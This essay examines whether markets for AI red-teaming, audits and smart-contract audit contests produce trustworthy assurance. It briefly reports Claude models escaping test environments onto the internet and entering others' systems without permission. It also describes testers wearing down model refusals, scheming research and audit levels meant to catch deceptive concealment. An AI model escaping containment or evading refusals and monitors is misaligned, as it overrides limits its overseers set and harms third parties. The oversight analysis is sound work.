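# Can competitive markets for red-teaming and audits produce real assurance of AI systems?

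## What would count as real assurance?

Third-party assurance of artificial intelligence means checking AI systems on behalf of people who cannot check them themselves. A company that builds a system pays an outside firm, or a crowd of freelance testers, to examine it and write up what they find. Customers, insurers, regulators and the public then decide how far to trust the system, often with little other evidence. Demand for this work is about to jump. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026.

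People were asking whether competition for such work produces reports worth believing long before AI audits existed. Accountants, credit-rating agencies and garages that test car emissions have long charged the people they assess. More recently, so have firms that inspect smart contracts, which are blockchain programs that hold and move money automatically. These markets have a longer record than the AI market, but to learn from it we need to know what the buyers hoped to get.

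Assurance is justified confidence that a system meets a stated claim, held by someone who cannot check for themselves. A reassuring logo can produce confidence without justifying it, and "this model is safe" is too vague a claim for anyone to confirm.

### Four kinds of check

Testers and auditors sell several different services, and sometimes sell one under the name of another. Red-teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or misbehave, as an adversary would. One successful attack is enough to show that a failure is possible, but finding none does much less to show that failure is impossible. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes AI red-teaming as lacking a coherent theoretical foundation, and infers from current practice that its main aim is coverage, a complete view of the ways a system might do harm. A team that finds no failures can list what it tried,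 but whether it tried enough is a matter of judgment.

Evaluation measures how well or how often a system does something, such as what share of a set of hacking exercises it can solve. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that red-teaming should not stand alone but should be part of what engineers call "test, evaluation, verification and validation". The US standards agency, NIST, has drafted a four-stage method for organisations to build evaluations around their own objectives, according to ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026). This suits a hospital choosing a transcription tool, but it is less useful to an outside reader, because the organisation chooses what to measure and a good score may not address the reader's concerns.

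An audit is an outside party's check of a system or organisation against stated claims or criteria, ending in a report. The auditor checks whether particular statements are true, such as that the company ran the tests it describes or that the model the public uses is the one the testers saw. An audit can therefore only be as informative as the claims it checks. If a developer claims only to have thought about safety before release, an auditor can confirm this, but readers will learn little about whether the system is safe. Usage of the term varies. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses "audit" only for checks on the technology and "assurance" for checks on both the technology and the process, partly because "audit" sounds punitive.

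Certification is a yes-or-no judgment of whether a system or its maker meets a list of requirements, so a certificate's value depends on what those requirements are. The *Catalog of General Ethical Requirements for AI Certification* (2024) includes red-teaming as a requirement. From a certificate of that kind, a customer could know that a red team had done its work without knowing how hard the team tried.

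*Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024) cites Wood and Duggan's warning that red-teaming "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about possible vulnerabilities. Engineers are probably less willing to show a tester the weak spots when they expect a grade than when they want help.

### Why honest assurance is hard to sell

Economists would call an audit a credence good: the seller knows better than the buyer what the buyer needs, and the buyer often cannot verify the quality of the service even after paying for it (Balafoutas and Kerschbamer, 2020). Car repair is the standard example. Like a mechanic, an auditor decides how much work the job requires, does the work, and then vouches that it was enough. The auditor can therefore do too little, do more than the job needs, or overcharge. In theory, under-auditing can persist even when auditors bid against each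 other for the contract, because the client has no good way to compare the work they are offering.

AI audits have a further difficulty that car repair lacks. A motorist pays for repairs to a car they drive themselves, but a developer pays an auditor for a report that other people will rely on. The developer may privately want a long list of flaws so that it can fix them before an attacker exploits them. In public, it will often prefer a report in which the auditor states that they found no serious flaws. A lazy auditor can write that report in much the same words as a careful one.

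Some evidence suggests that buyers want better than this. In *The State of Audit Quality*, Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025) asked 17 members of company audit committees, the directors who supervise the auditor of a firm's accounts, to make 12 choices each between pairs of hypothetical audit teams. A team's record of accurate opinions explained more of the choices than its experience, regulatory record or quality controls, though good communication with the committee counted for about as much. This is encouraging, but participants were told how often each team had been right, which real buyers struggle to find out. Audit committees also have a duty to supervise the auditor that a product team hurrying towards a launch does not have.

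When people can't observe the quality of an audit directly, they judge it by substitutes. *Measuring Audit Quality* (Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, 2021) treats audit quality as unobservable and cites survey evidence that individual investors look for competent auditors, while audit professionals look for compliance with auditing standards. Neither guarantees a sound audit, because a competent auditor can still make mistakes and one who follows every required step can still miss fraud.

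### A test, with numbers

A better criterion is that a report gives real assurance if a bad system would probably have received a different report.

If 200 of 1,000 AI systems have a serious flaw, a reader who knows nothing else about a system should put its chance of a flaw at 20%. A test with a detection rate of 50%, meaning a 50% chance of finding a serious flaw when one exists, would identify 100 of the 200 flawed systems. The other 100 would get clean reports, as would the 800 sound systems, so 100 of the 900 clean reports, or about 11%, would belong to flawed systems.

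A test with a 5% detection rate catches only 10 of the 200 flawed systems, so about 19% of the 990 systems with clean reports are flawed. The reader's estimate before the test was 20%, so they have learned almost nothing from a clean report, although it may look exactly like one from the stronger test.

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Write p for the chance of a flaw before the test and d for the detection rate, and suppose that the test raises no false alarms and the auditor reports honestly. Then

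chance of a flaw after a clean report = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)].

Under the formula, a test needs a detection rate of about 79% to lower the reader's estimate from 20% to 5%, and about 96% to lower it to 1%. If "probably" means more often than not, even the test with a 50% detection rate is only on the borderline of real assurance.

An auditor who signed 1,000 clean reports without doing any work would still be right 800 times if 80% of those reports were deserved. Doxey and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which auditor A signs a boilerplate opinion without doing any work, auditor B audits thoroughly, and both opinions turn out to be correct. They argue that the worry about A is about the errors A would make over time, and that across a whole market such errors show up as restatements, which are corrections to published accounts. By that measure American auditing looks good.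 Serious restatements have been rare since 2007 against the usual 5% rule of thumb, even though the chair of the US audit regulator has called a 46% rate of deficiencies at inspection "unacceptably high".

That reply has some force for company accounts, where there are many comparable audits and errors often surface. But a low error rate may reflect honest clients rather than good auditors. If only 2% of accounts were wrong, auditor A would be right 98% of the time. Restatements also miss errors that nobody caught. Advanced AI has few developers and a short history, so a reader cannot rely on the market's average and has to ask directly how well an auditor detects problems.

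### Detection, reporting, disclosure

The arithmetic so far assumes an honest auditor. Suppose instead that the auditor with the 50% test keeps quiet about half of what they find, and that nobody outside can see this. Of the 200 flawed systems, the auditor catches 100 but reports only 50, so the share of flaws reported falls from 50% to 25%. The other 150 flawed systems get clean reports, which makes up about 16% of the 950 clean reports issued.

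Accounting scholars have long separated these two steps. DeAngelo (1981), as quoted by both Doxey and colleagues and Rajgopal and colleagues, defined audit quality as the probability that an auditor will both discover a breach in the client's accounting system and report it. The two chances multiply (here 50% times 50%, or 25%), so improving one helps little if the other is close to zero. DeAngelo's definition uses the market's assessment of this probability, and that assessment may be wrong.

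Both kinds of failure turn up in practice. Rajgopal and colleagues classified the complaints against auditors in 141 enforcement releases from the US securities regulator and 153 class-action lawsuits. The most common complaint, made in 200 cases, was a failure to gather enough competent evidence, which is a failure of detection. Lack of independence from the client, which can affect whether auditors report what they know, came up in 122. Most of these cases were settled, so the complaints remain allegations, and the sample can't be used to estimate how common bad audits are because it includes only audits that drew complaints.

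DeAngelo's definition leaves out whether the auditor's findings reach the reader, which matters a good deal for AI. An auditor of company accounts writes a public opinion, but an AI tester often writes for the developer, who decides what to publish. Suppose a developer commissions two independent, honest audits, each with a 50% chance of detecting a flaw, and publishes one clean report if either auditor supplies it. A flawed system then has a 75% chance of getting a clean report published, even though neither auditor has done anything wrong. A reader who sees that report should again believe there is about a 16% chance of a flaw.

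Disclosure also covers the details of the work. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* proposes questions that any red-team exercise should answer, including which version of the system the team attacked, what threat it was testing for and what it would have counted as success. A reader without those answers cannot estimate a detection rate.

A clean report is worth believing when the test can detect flaws, the auditor reports any that the test finds, and the reader hears about them. A market can fail at any one of these while doing well at the other two.

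### The AI Assurance Levels

In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy chief at OpenAI, and his co-authors proposed a scale for how far an audit can be relied on. Brundage founded AVERI, a nonprofit that campaigns for independent audits of the most advanced AI. Fortune (2026) reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million, that its funders included the AI Underwriting Company, and that Brundage described it as a think tank that was not trying to win big companies as customers.

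The scale has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which grade how confident the auditor is in a conclusion, so an auditor could be highly confident that a company's safeguards are poor. That confidence depends heavily on access. With black-box access, an auditor can only put inputs into a system and read the outputs. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the inside, such as the model's intermediate reasoning. White-box access gives full access to the system, including the weights, which are the numbers produced by training.

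| Level | Time and access | What the auditor can detect | What the auditor cannot rule out |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; black-box access, some reasoning traces and a few internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps between policy and paperwork | Abilities that take skill to draw out; gaps between paperwork and practice; any deliberate concealment |
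| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; gray-box access, internal records, staff interviews | Negligence; favourable test results that the company cherry-picked | Problems in areas the auditor did not sample; hidden systems; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment; major training runs that the company did not disclose | Collusion between several parties; tampering with the monitoring equipment or the hardware |
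| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, checks on the hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, down to fairly small hidden training runs | Evasion techniques that nobody has yet thought of |

Each level differs from the one below it mainly in how much more dishonesty the audit could withstand. At AAL-1, the auditor largely takes the company's statements at face value. A typical conclusion would be that three weeks of testing found no evidence that the system can reliably help with novel cyberattacks. At AAL-2, the auditor re-runs some of the company's own tests and confirms that the model being examined is the one on sale, but still assumes that nobody is actively lying. AAL-3 is the first level that requires the auditor's funding to come from someone other than the audited company. AAL-4 borrows its standard from arms control, where each side expects the other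 to cheat if it can.

The levels also differ in how much of a company they cover. Brundage et al. worry about "abstraction errors", in which an auditor's conclusions are correct for what they examined but wrong for the company as a whole. For example, the flagship product may be tightly controlled while an internal research model with wider permissions goes unexamined. Or the company may relax a filter or connect a new tool the week after the auditor leaves, changing the risk the same model poses. An AAL-1 audit is exposed to most of these errors, and its conclusions soon become outdated.

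The paper estimated, with very high uncertainty, that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and AAL-3 and AAL-4 several million dollars a year. It recommended AAL-1 as a floor for all frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. It judged AAL-3 very difficult at the time and AAL-4 infeasible. It suggested that the company publish a summary and the auditor attest that it is fair, and it also called for an official overseer for auditors.

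The AAL scheme's vocabulary is a real improvement on "independently tested" because it requires auditors to state what they took on trust. But the scheme defines its levels by time, access and method, with no detection rate for any of them. More months and deeper access ought to raise the rate, but the paper includes no estimate of how much. An insurer with an AAL-1 report would have to guess whether a 20% risk had fallen to 11% or 19%.

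## Who buys and sells AI audits and red-teaming today?

Until 2026, AI developers in the United States brought in outside testers voluntarily, and no state or federal law required them to hire an auditor. Six of the largest companies have now promised the White House that they will hire auditors, and Illinois will require the biggest developers to have an annual audit from 2028.

### The White House accord

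President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as two pages long, including a page of signatures. Anthropic had already reported four cases in which its Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other people's systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own.

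According to webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous abilities and to stop them from hacking into systems. An internal team would make sure this monitoring worked, and an independent external auditor or evaluator would also check it. A committee of independent directors would receive their reports and make sure the company fixed any problems.

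The auditor checks whether the company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what they are intended to do. Suppose a developer's only safeguard against chemical weapons is a filter that blocks questions about 50 named substances. If the filter blocks all 50, the auditor can truthfully report that it works as intended, even though anyone could get round it by asking about a substance that isn't on the list.

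The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes a White House statement that each company would form an internal team and hire an external auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. A company can therefore hire its auditor a month before it settles the standards the auditor is supposed to check. The auditor may well help write them, which could improve the standards but would leave the auditor checking its own work.

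As Stan points out, the accord also sets no date by which auditors must finish. It does not define who qualifies as an auditor or what makes one independent. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no enforcement mechanism. A company could meet the deadline by signing a contract on December 31 with any firm it considers independent, for a narrow piece of work with no end date.

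Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the developers' "self-policing". Duball notes that Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with bad actors but left out the Federal Trade Commission, which polices deceptive claims by businesses. The commission is the federal agency one would expect to act if a company falsely advertised an independent audit. Trump also seemed to doubt that outsiders could audit the models, telling reporters that it was "very hard to have somebody to come out and get into these models".

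The companies agreed to meet regularly to develop safety standards, so the customers for audits may write the standards that auditors apply. The companies know the technology best. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called the accord "a start", and the text says it may make sense to turn the promises into law later.

### Illinois goes further than California and New York

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, on 6 July 2026. Large developers will have to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks and update it every year, according to the summary on the legislation-tracking site BillTrack50. An outside auditor will check whether they are complying with the act. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that most of the act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and the audit requirement a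 year later.

The Illinois law fills several gaps in the accord. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, auditors must have demonstrated expertise in the safety of frontier (most advanced) models and no financial conflicts. They must assess the developer's internal controls as well as its "substantial compliance" with the law. The developer must then publish a summary of the findings and a redacted version of the report, and send both to the state's attorney general and emergency management agency.

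It also protects whistleblowers and sets up confidential channels for employees to report safety concerns, as Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains. This could improve audits if it makes staff more willing to discuss problems that management would rather keep quiet. But the developer still hires the auditor and writes the safety plan that the auditor checks it against.

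California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act require developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but not to have anyone check what they publish. Campaigners pushed for compulsory audits in both states and lost, according to MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight*. Only the state attorney general can enforce these laws or Illinois's SB 315, so a customer misled by a worthless audit report could not sue under any of them. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois law as part of a broader shift from trusting developers' own documents to verifying them.

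The European Union has a softer version of the same idea. Its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code developers can sign to help show they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter commits signatories to having qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models, in addition to their own tests. A developer can skip the independent tests if the new model is at least as safe as one that has already been fully assessed, or if it has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to appoint one. The second exemption is realistic when so few evaluators exist, but it also means that developers lose nothing from the shortage.

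### Who sells the work

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, divides the people who might do AI audits into two professions. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and how attackers might exploit them. Assurance professionals know how to examine a company's controls and weigh the evidence that they work. Desai argues that neither background automatically qualifies someone to assess every part of an AI system.

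The best-known technical evaluators are small research organisations. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) has built its own sets of tasks to measure how well models can carry out AI research by themselves. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. METR is a non-profit funded mainly by donations. It has said that it does not take payment from developers for its evaluations, although some have given it free access to models and computing credits. Refusing payment removes the most obvious conflict of interest, but METR still depends on developers for access, and a developer that disliked its last report could leave it out of testing before the next launch.

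Government institutes also depend on developers for access to models. Taxpayers fund Britain's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In August 2024 the American institute, then under another name, announced voluntary agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. Governments can offer classified knowledge about weapons, which private testers usually lack.

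Red-teaming companies such as Gray Swan and Irregular attack models for a fee. The developer is normally the client and sees the results first. It also decides how long the attack lasts and which version of the model the attackers get.

The assurance side includes accounting firms and firms like Schellman, the cybersecurity assessment company that Desai runs. They already examine companies' security, often through a SOC 2 examination, in which an accountant reports on a company's controls over the data it holds. The examination can cover several months of operation, and the auditor sees records and talks to staff. The client pays and can change firms afterwards. Desai reports that the American accountants' professional body and AIUC, a company that certifies AI agents, now offer a joint service that pairs SOC 2 examinations with technical tests repeated every quarter.

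Prices for auditing a frontier developer are hard to find. The accord sets no fee or minimum budget. The closest thing to a public price is the cost estimate that came with the AI Assurance Levels, which was not a record of what anyone had paid. Without real prices, an outsider cannot tell whether a developer bought a few days of a junior tester's time or several months of work by specialists.

### What developers say they want from outside testers

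The fullest description of how developers use these services is a report on third-party assessments by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic set up in 2023. The report gives the buyers' view and omits fees and contract terms, but it openly describes the limits of each method. It sorts third-party assessments by purpose into confirmation, robustness and supplementation.

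Confirmation means checking the developer's own safety work, and is closest to what the accord calls for. Assessors may re-run some of the developer's tests, usually those whose results were surprising or close to a danger threshold. The Forum says this often reveals subtle errors, such as a biased scoring method or a result that changes when someone rewords the question slightly. But re-running a test requires a nearly identical version of the model and full records of the original test, which assessors often struggle to get.

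Assessors can also check a developer's work without running tests themselves. They might ask whether a test of knowledge about pathogens measures the ability to make a biological weapon, or whether success at hacking puzzles predicts success in real attacks. They can also look for bad reasoning in the developer's whole argument for releasing a model, such as treating a lack of evidence of danger as evidence of safety. The Forum concedes that documents show how a company designed its safeguards but may not show how they perform. Someone reading the design documents would probably not find out that an engineer had switched a safeguard off.

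Robustness work is more demanding because the assessors use their own methods instead of repeating the developer's. Adversarial testers, for example, may try to wear down a model's refusals over a long conversation or disguise a forbidden request. The Forum reports that such tests often show that safety training is shallow and that the harmful abilities are still there. This seems the most likely of the three kinds of work to catch a flaw that the developer's own staff missed. But the results depend heavily on the testers' skill, and the Forum acknowledges that even experts may miss new kinds of attack.

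The Forum also says that "internal assessors who are sufficiently independent" can carry out open-ended assessments, a form of robustness work. A separate internal team may do this well, but its members still work for the developer, so an outside reader has no more reason to trust them than to trust any other employee. That reader would also not expect a report about third parties to include their work.

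Supplementation means hiring outside experts to add to the developer's own capacity, for instance by having biologists design a test for dangerous biological knowledge. The experts may improve the test a great deal, but the Forum says this kind of work is less about evaluating safety claims than about adding expertise or staff. A developer could truthfully announce that leading biologists had worked on its safety testing even if none of them had judged whether the model was safe.

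The developer controls the terms in all of this. The Forum writes that developers may engage assessors "at the times and depths most likely to produce meaningful test signals", and that they should give assessors only the minimum information necessary. Assessors also have to show that they can keep secrets before they get access. Caution is reasonable because a leak could expose a model's weights or give attackers a list of its weaknesses. But the company being assessed decides what information is necessary, and an assessor who gets too little may not know what is missing.

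The report explicitly excludes broader AI auditing and checks on regulatory compliance. Illinois will require those services, and the accord's check on internal controls also looks more like an audit than like most of the testing the Forum describes. An evaluator who has tested models before launch may not be prepared to examine how a whole company manages risk.

### An auditor's objections

Desai welcomes the accord but thinks it has a serious loophole. It never defines a qualified or independent assessor, so two developers could keep the same promise with audits of "vastly different levels of rigor and objectivity". Desai describes an assessor that agrees to a narrow scope, runs its tests and issues a favourable report. If it had helped design the controls it was testing, it would have a reason to judge them leniently. Customers might also read the report as an endorsement of the whole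 system, even if the main risks lay outside the agreed scope.

Desai wants minimum qualifications for assessors, disclosure of their business ties to the developer, and independent review of their work. Reports should explain what the assessor examined and left out. Accreditation, in which an outside body vouches for the assessor, could help "where appropriate".

These proposals would also benefit Schellman, which sells accredited AI assurance, as Desai's article discloses. If buyers came to expect accreditation, the firm would have an advantage over research groups and freelance red-teamers who may be better at breaking models but have never sought it. That is a reason to be careful with the proposals, but the complaint about missing definitions is valid, and anyone can confirm it by reading the accord.

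The Forum also wants an accreditation scheme and more consistent methods, so the buyers and at least one seller agree on a lot. They disagree about how much discretion developers should have. The Forum describes outside assessment as something developers use "where appropriate", in whatever mix suits them. Desai wants some terms fixed in advance, including the assessor's freedom to report bad news when the client disputes a finding or tries to narrow the scope. That freedom matters most to an outside reader, because a developer with a dangerous model has the strongest reason to misuse its discretion.

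### Few buyers, few testers and no agreed standard

There are few buyers. The accord has six signatories, and Microsoft and Amazon are not among them. New York's law covers developers with annual revenue above $500 million (The Paypers, *New York RAISE Act*, 2026), a threshold that excludes most start-ups. An evaluator that earned equal income from three of these companies would lose a third of it if one left, so it would have a financial reason not to publish findings that a client disliked.

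The Forum says that few organisations can carry out rigorous and secure assessments, and few people know both AI and a field like biosecurity. It warns that the supply of testers will not grow enough without a clear way to fund it. In MultiState's view, the delay before the Illinois audits begin gives about a year and a half to build the necessary expertise. The companies that signed the accord gave themselves four weeks from the December meeting.

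There is also no agreement on what an audit should cover. The accord concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems. According to *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI*, AVERI, the non-profit behind the AI Assurance Levels, also wants auditors to examine how well a company protects personal data and whether users become emotionally dependent on its products. Two auditors could each do an honest job and still produce reports that customers could not compare. The Forum already sees this problem in tests of what models can do.

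Auditors are scarce and six rich customers need them by New Year's Eve, but the best evaluators can insist on more time, deeper access and the right to publish only if those customers need them in particular. Under the accord, a company can hire anyone it considers independent, so an evaluator who asks for three months and full access to the model has to compete with a firm that will accept three weeks and a folder of policies. Some developers will probably choose the more demanding evaluator anyway, because they want to know what is wrong with their models. A rule about who qualifies as an auditor would put pressure on the others. The Illinois requirement for proven expertise is a step towards such a rule, but no developer has to meet it before 2028.

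## How do audit contests work, and where do their incentives fail?

AI developers choose their testers from a small field. Since 2021, smart contract developers have also been able to hold audit contests, in which they publish their code and pay whoever finds flaws in it. Testers share a prize pool according to the flaws they report before a deadline. Code4rena, which invented the format, announced in May 2026 that it was closing, but other platforms still run contests.

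An audit contest pays testers for the flaws they report. A tester who reports nothing earns nothing, so they have little reason to keep quiet about a flaw unless they could make more by exploiting it after launch. An auditor on a fixed fee, by contrast, earns the same for a clean report as for a list of flaws, and the clean report is more likely to please the client. The weakness of contests is that testers may miss flaws, because none of them has to read any particular line of code.

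### From prize pool to payout

Under Code4rena's rules, the sponsor (the project that wanted its code tested) put up the prize pool and opened the code to testers, usually for one to three weeks. Anyone could register, so beginners competed with professionals. Testers reported each serious flaw separately, rating it High or Medium, and put all the minor ones into a single report. They also had to provide enough proof for the judge to confirm a flaw without doing extra research or writing code.

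The judge then decided which reports were valid, which described the same flaw, and how severe each flaw was. The sponsor could comment during judging, and both sides had 48 hours to object after the judge made preliminary decisions. After the payout, Code4rena typically published a report of the valid findings and usually released all the submissions, including the rejected ones. Outside readers could therefore learn much more about a contest than most AI developers reveal about their own testing, although a sponsor could ask to keep the code or the findings private.

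Code4rena's *Awarding* sets out how the judge's decisions turned into money. Each report of a High flaw earned

shares = 10 × 0.85^(n − 1) / n,

where n is the number of reports of that flaw. For a Medium flaw, the 10 becomes a 3. Dividing the prize pool by all the shares issued gives the value of one share.

The formula reduces the pay for common finds by shrinking the reward with the factor of 0.85 and then dividing it among the n finders. A tester who alone finds a High flaw gets 10 shares. Three finders get about 2.41 each, or 7.23 in total, and ten finders split only 2.3. A tester therefore earns more from a Medium flaw that no one else finds (3 shares) than from a High flaw that two others also find.

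In an example from Code4rena, testers share $5,000 in prizes for two high-severity flaws. The only tester to find one of them gets $4,799. The 19 testers who reported the other get between $4 and $22 each, depending partly on how well they explained it. Code4rena also paid a 30% bonus for the report that the judge chose for publication, and set aside a tenth of the main pool for the tester with the best record of rare finds and another tenth for the one who found the most overall.

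This makes sense for the sponsor, who only needs to hear about a flaw once. A tester who expects others to report the same flaw would do better to search elsewhere. But an attacker is also likely to find a flaw that 19 people can find, and the sponsor is relying on someone to write it up for a few dollars.

Len (2024), in *On The Limitations of Audit Competitions*, worried that some code may go unread in a contest, because testers look for the kind of severe flaw they specialise in, skip code that seems unlikely to contain one, and move on to the next contest. Payouts for common minor flaws sometimes came to less than $1. Unlike an audit firm, a contest can't assign someone to read the neglected code. Len wrote for Runtime Verification, which sells conventional audits, and advised small projects to spend half their initial security budget on such a firm. That's a reason to discount the advice,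 but the worry about unread code follows directly from the payout formula.

### Reporting the same flaw twice

Code4rena also designed the formula to deter people from entering under several names. Without the factor of 0.85, finders would split 10 shares equally. One of two finders could then open a second account, report the flaw again and collect two-thirds of the shares instead of half. A sole finder could do the same and lose nothing. With the factor, a sole finder who reports twice gets 8.5 shares instead of 10.

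Reporting a flaw under two names can still pay when someone else has found it, as Drastic Watermelon (2025), a pseudonymous contest entrant, showed in *The Sybilooor's Guide to Audit Competition Math*. If two people each report the flaw once, they get 4.25 shares each. If one of them reports it under two names, each of the three reports earns 2.41 shares, so the cheat collects 4.82 and the honest finder gets 43% fewer shares than before. These figures use Code4rena's formula before any bonuses.

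| Finders of a High flaw | Shares each if all are honest | Shares for one finder who reports twice | Gain or loss from cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.00 | 8.50 | −1.50 |
| 2 | 4.25 | 4.82 | +0.57 |
| 3 | 2.41 | 3.07 | +0.66 |
| 5 | 1.04 | 1.48 | +0.44 |
| 10 | 0.23 | 0.36 | +0.13 |

A tester who cheats by reporting the same flaw from two accounts doesn't usually know whether anyone else has found it. If there is at most one rival who has, the second report is profitable on average only if the cheat is at least about 73% sure that the rival exists. But some platforms judge reports while the contest is still open, and testers may learn from the judge's feedback that their report is a duplicate. The cheat can then report each flaw once, wait for the feedback, and use the second account only where it is profitable.

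Drastic Watermelon thought practical obstacles protected contests better than the formula did. Platforms can ask for identity documents and tax details, and judges may notice that two accounts always find the same flaws or write in the same style. Drastic Watermelon also suggested that AI-text detectors would expose anyone who used a chatbot to reword their reports. That defence looks weaker now that honest testers use AI too. The essay shows that cheating can be profitable but has no data on how often people do it.

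A formula that halved what every report earned for each extra report would remove the temptation to report the same flaw from several accounts. Two finders would get 5 shares each. If one of them reported twice, that finder would get 2.5 shares for each report, still 5 in total, and using three or more accounts would lose money. But ten finders would earn about 0.02 shares each instead of 0.23, so they would have even less reason to report an easy flaw.

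Duplicate accounts take money from honest testers and can make one person's conclusion look as though several people reached it independently, but they do not hide flaws from the sponsor.

### How much does a bigger crowd add?

Contest platforms advertise the size of their crowds. Consensys Diligence's *Diving deep into Audit Contests Analytics and Economics* tested the value of those crowds using about three years of Code4rena's reports. For each contest, it identified the smallest group of testers who together had found every flaw in the report. The number of testers credited with a find almost doubled over the period, growing by about 1.2 a month, but the smallest sufficient group stayed about the same size.

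A sponsor could not have hired just those few people instead of running the contest, because nobody can tell who they are until it is over. The group would also have found only the flaws that somebody reported, and the code may contain others.

Consensys Diligence therefore tried a more realistic method. It ranked testers by skill with an algorithm designed for ranking game players, then added them to each contest in order, starting with the best. It valued a High flaw at 9 points, a Medium at 3 and anything else at 1. The first few skilled testers accounted for much of the value, and each later one tended to add less. When it removed the best testers instead, the rest still found a decent share of the value.

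The ranking used results from the same contests that the analysis examined, so picking testers by skill probably looked more effective than it would be for a sponsor choosing in advance. The evidence that the wider crowd keeps adding value is also fairly weak, because the statistical test failed to show that the curve had levelled off but did not show that it was still changing.

In contests where one of the ten highest-ranked testers found anything, flaws that only that tester reported made up about 9% of the total value on average. If that tester had been busy elsewhere, the sponsor would have received a shorter report without knowing that anything was missing. In August 2024, Len counted ten contests running at the same time on the five main platforms, far too many for any one expert to examine properly.

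Consensys Diligence warned readers not to conclude that contests should stop. It had not compared contests with conventional audits or bug bounties, and it could not tell what effect a larger or smaller prize pool would have had.

### Platforms compete for sponsors

Sponsors choose the platform but have trouble judging how hard a crowd will search. Tong's *Choosing an Audit Competition* describes how rival platforms took advantage of this. Tong works for Zellic, the audit firm that bought Code4rena in 2024, so the essay is partly an advertisement. But anyone can check some of its examples against public leaderboards.

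One platform claimed 573 participants for a $1.2 million contest in which only 58 people submitted a valid finding. Another claimed 601 participants, of whom about 50 scored more than one point. Some platforms count anyone who clicks a button to join as a participant. A sales presentation for a third contest, with a $60,000 prize pool, showed 248 high-severity findings. A pool of that size usually covers about 3,000 lines of code, which would mean a severe flaw every 12 lines. Tong concluded that the platform had counted duplicate reports.

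The count of 58 valid submitters underestimates how much searching took place, because a tester can read code carefully and find nothing. The figure of 573 is clearly an overestimate. Code4rena's documentation promoted its community of more than 10,000 auditors, but that number counts registrations, so a sponsor could learn little from it either.

Other platforms paid well-known testers not to work with competitors, then advertised exclusive access to them. According to Tong, these agreements did not require testers to enter any particular contest or to work hard in the ones they entered.

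Competition also made conditional prize pools more or less standard across the major platforms. Under a conditional pool, the sponsor gets most of its money back if nobody finds a serious flaw. Tong wrote that these pools generally reduce turnout and that Code4rena had argued against them for that reason. But Tong's *Code4rena will run audit contests for free* describes a 96% conditional pool as Code4rena's own standard offer, with the other 4% going to the best reports on minor issues.

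Suppose a sponsor offers $100,000 on those terms. A tester who thinks there is a 50% chance that anybody will find a serious flaw should expect a pool of $52,000. If the code has already been through several audits and the tester puts the chance at 10%, the expected pool is only $13,600. A good tester therefore has less reason to spend two weeks on code that looks clean. When such a contest ends with no serious findings, the code may be sound, or the best testers may have assumed it was and entered a different contest.

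Conditional pools also put more money at stake in the judge's decisions. When the only serious finding is a Medium, the sponsor owes $96,000 if the judge accepts it and nothing from that part of the pool if the judge downgrades it. The sponsor therefore has a motive to argue for a downgrade, and it is allowed to do so. A judge whom neither side employs provides some protection, but an unconditional pool would remove the motive.

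Code4rena also cut its platform fee to zero, though sponsors still paid for the prize pool and the judge. Tong said that contest platforms were simple, interchangeable software whose value lay in their communities, and that Zellic would make its money from private audits. Contests would help Zellic by making its clients more secure and by supplying recruits to Zenith, another of its audit businesses. Dropping the fee was good for small projects, but it made the platform depend on its owner's profits from other work. Tong said that the policy might change if demand grew too fast.

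### The Fusaka contest and the end of Code4rena

The format could still attract a very large crowd. In September 2025 the Ethereum Foundation, a non-profit that supports the Ethereum blockchain, opened a four-week contest to test an upgrade called Fusaka before launch. Valid findings would earn double points in the first week and 1.5 times the usual points in the second, according to the foundation's *Fusaka $2,000,000 Audit Contest!* (2025).

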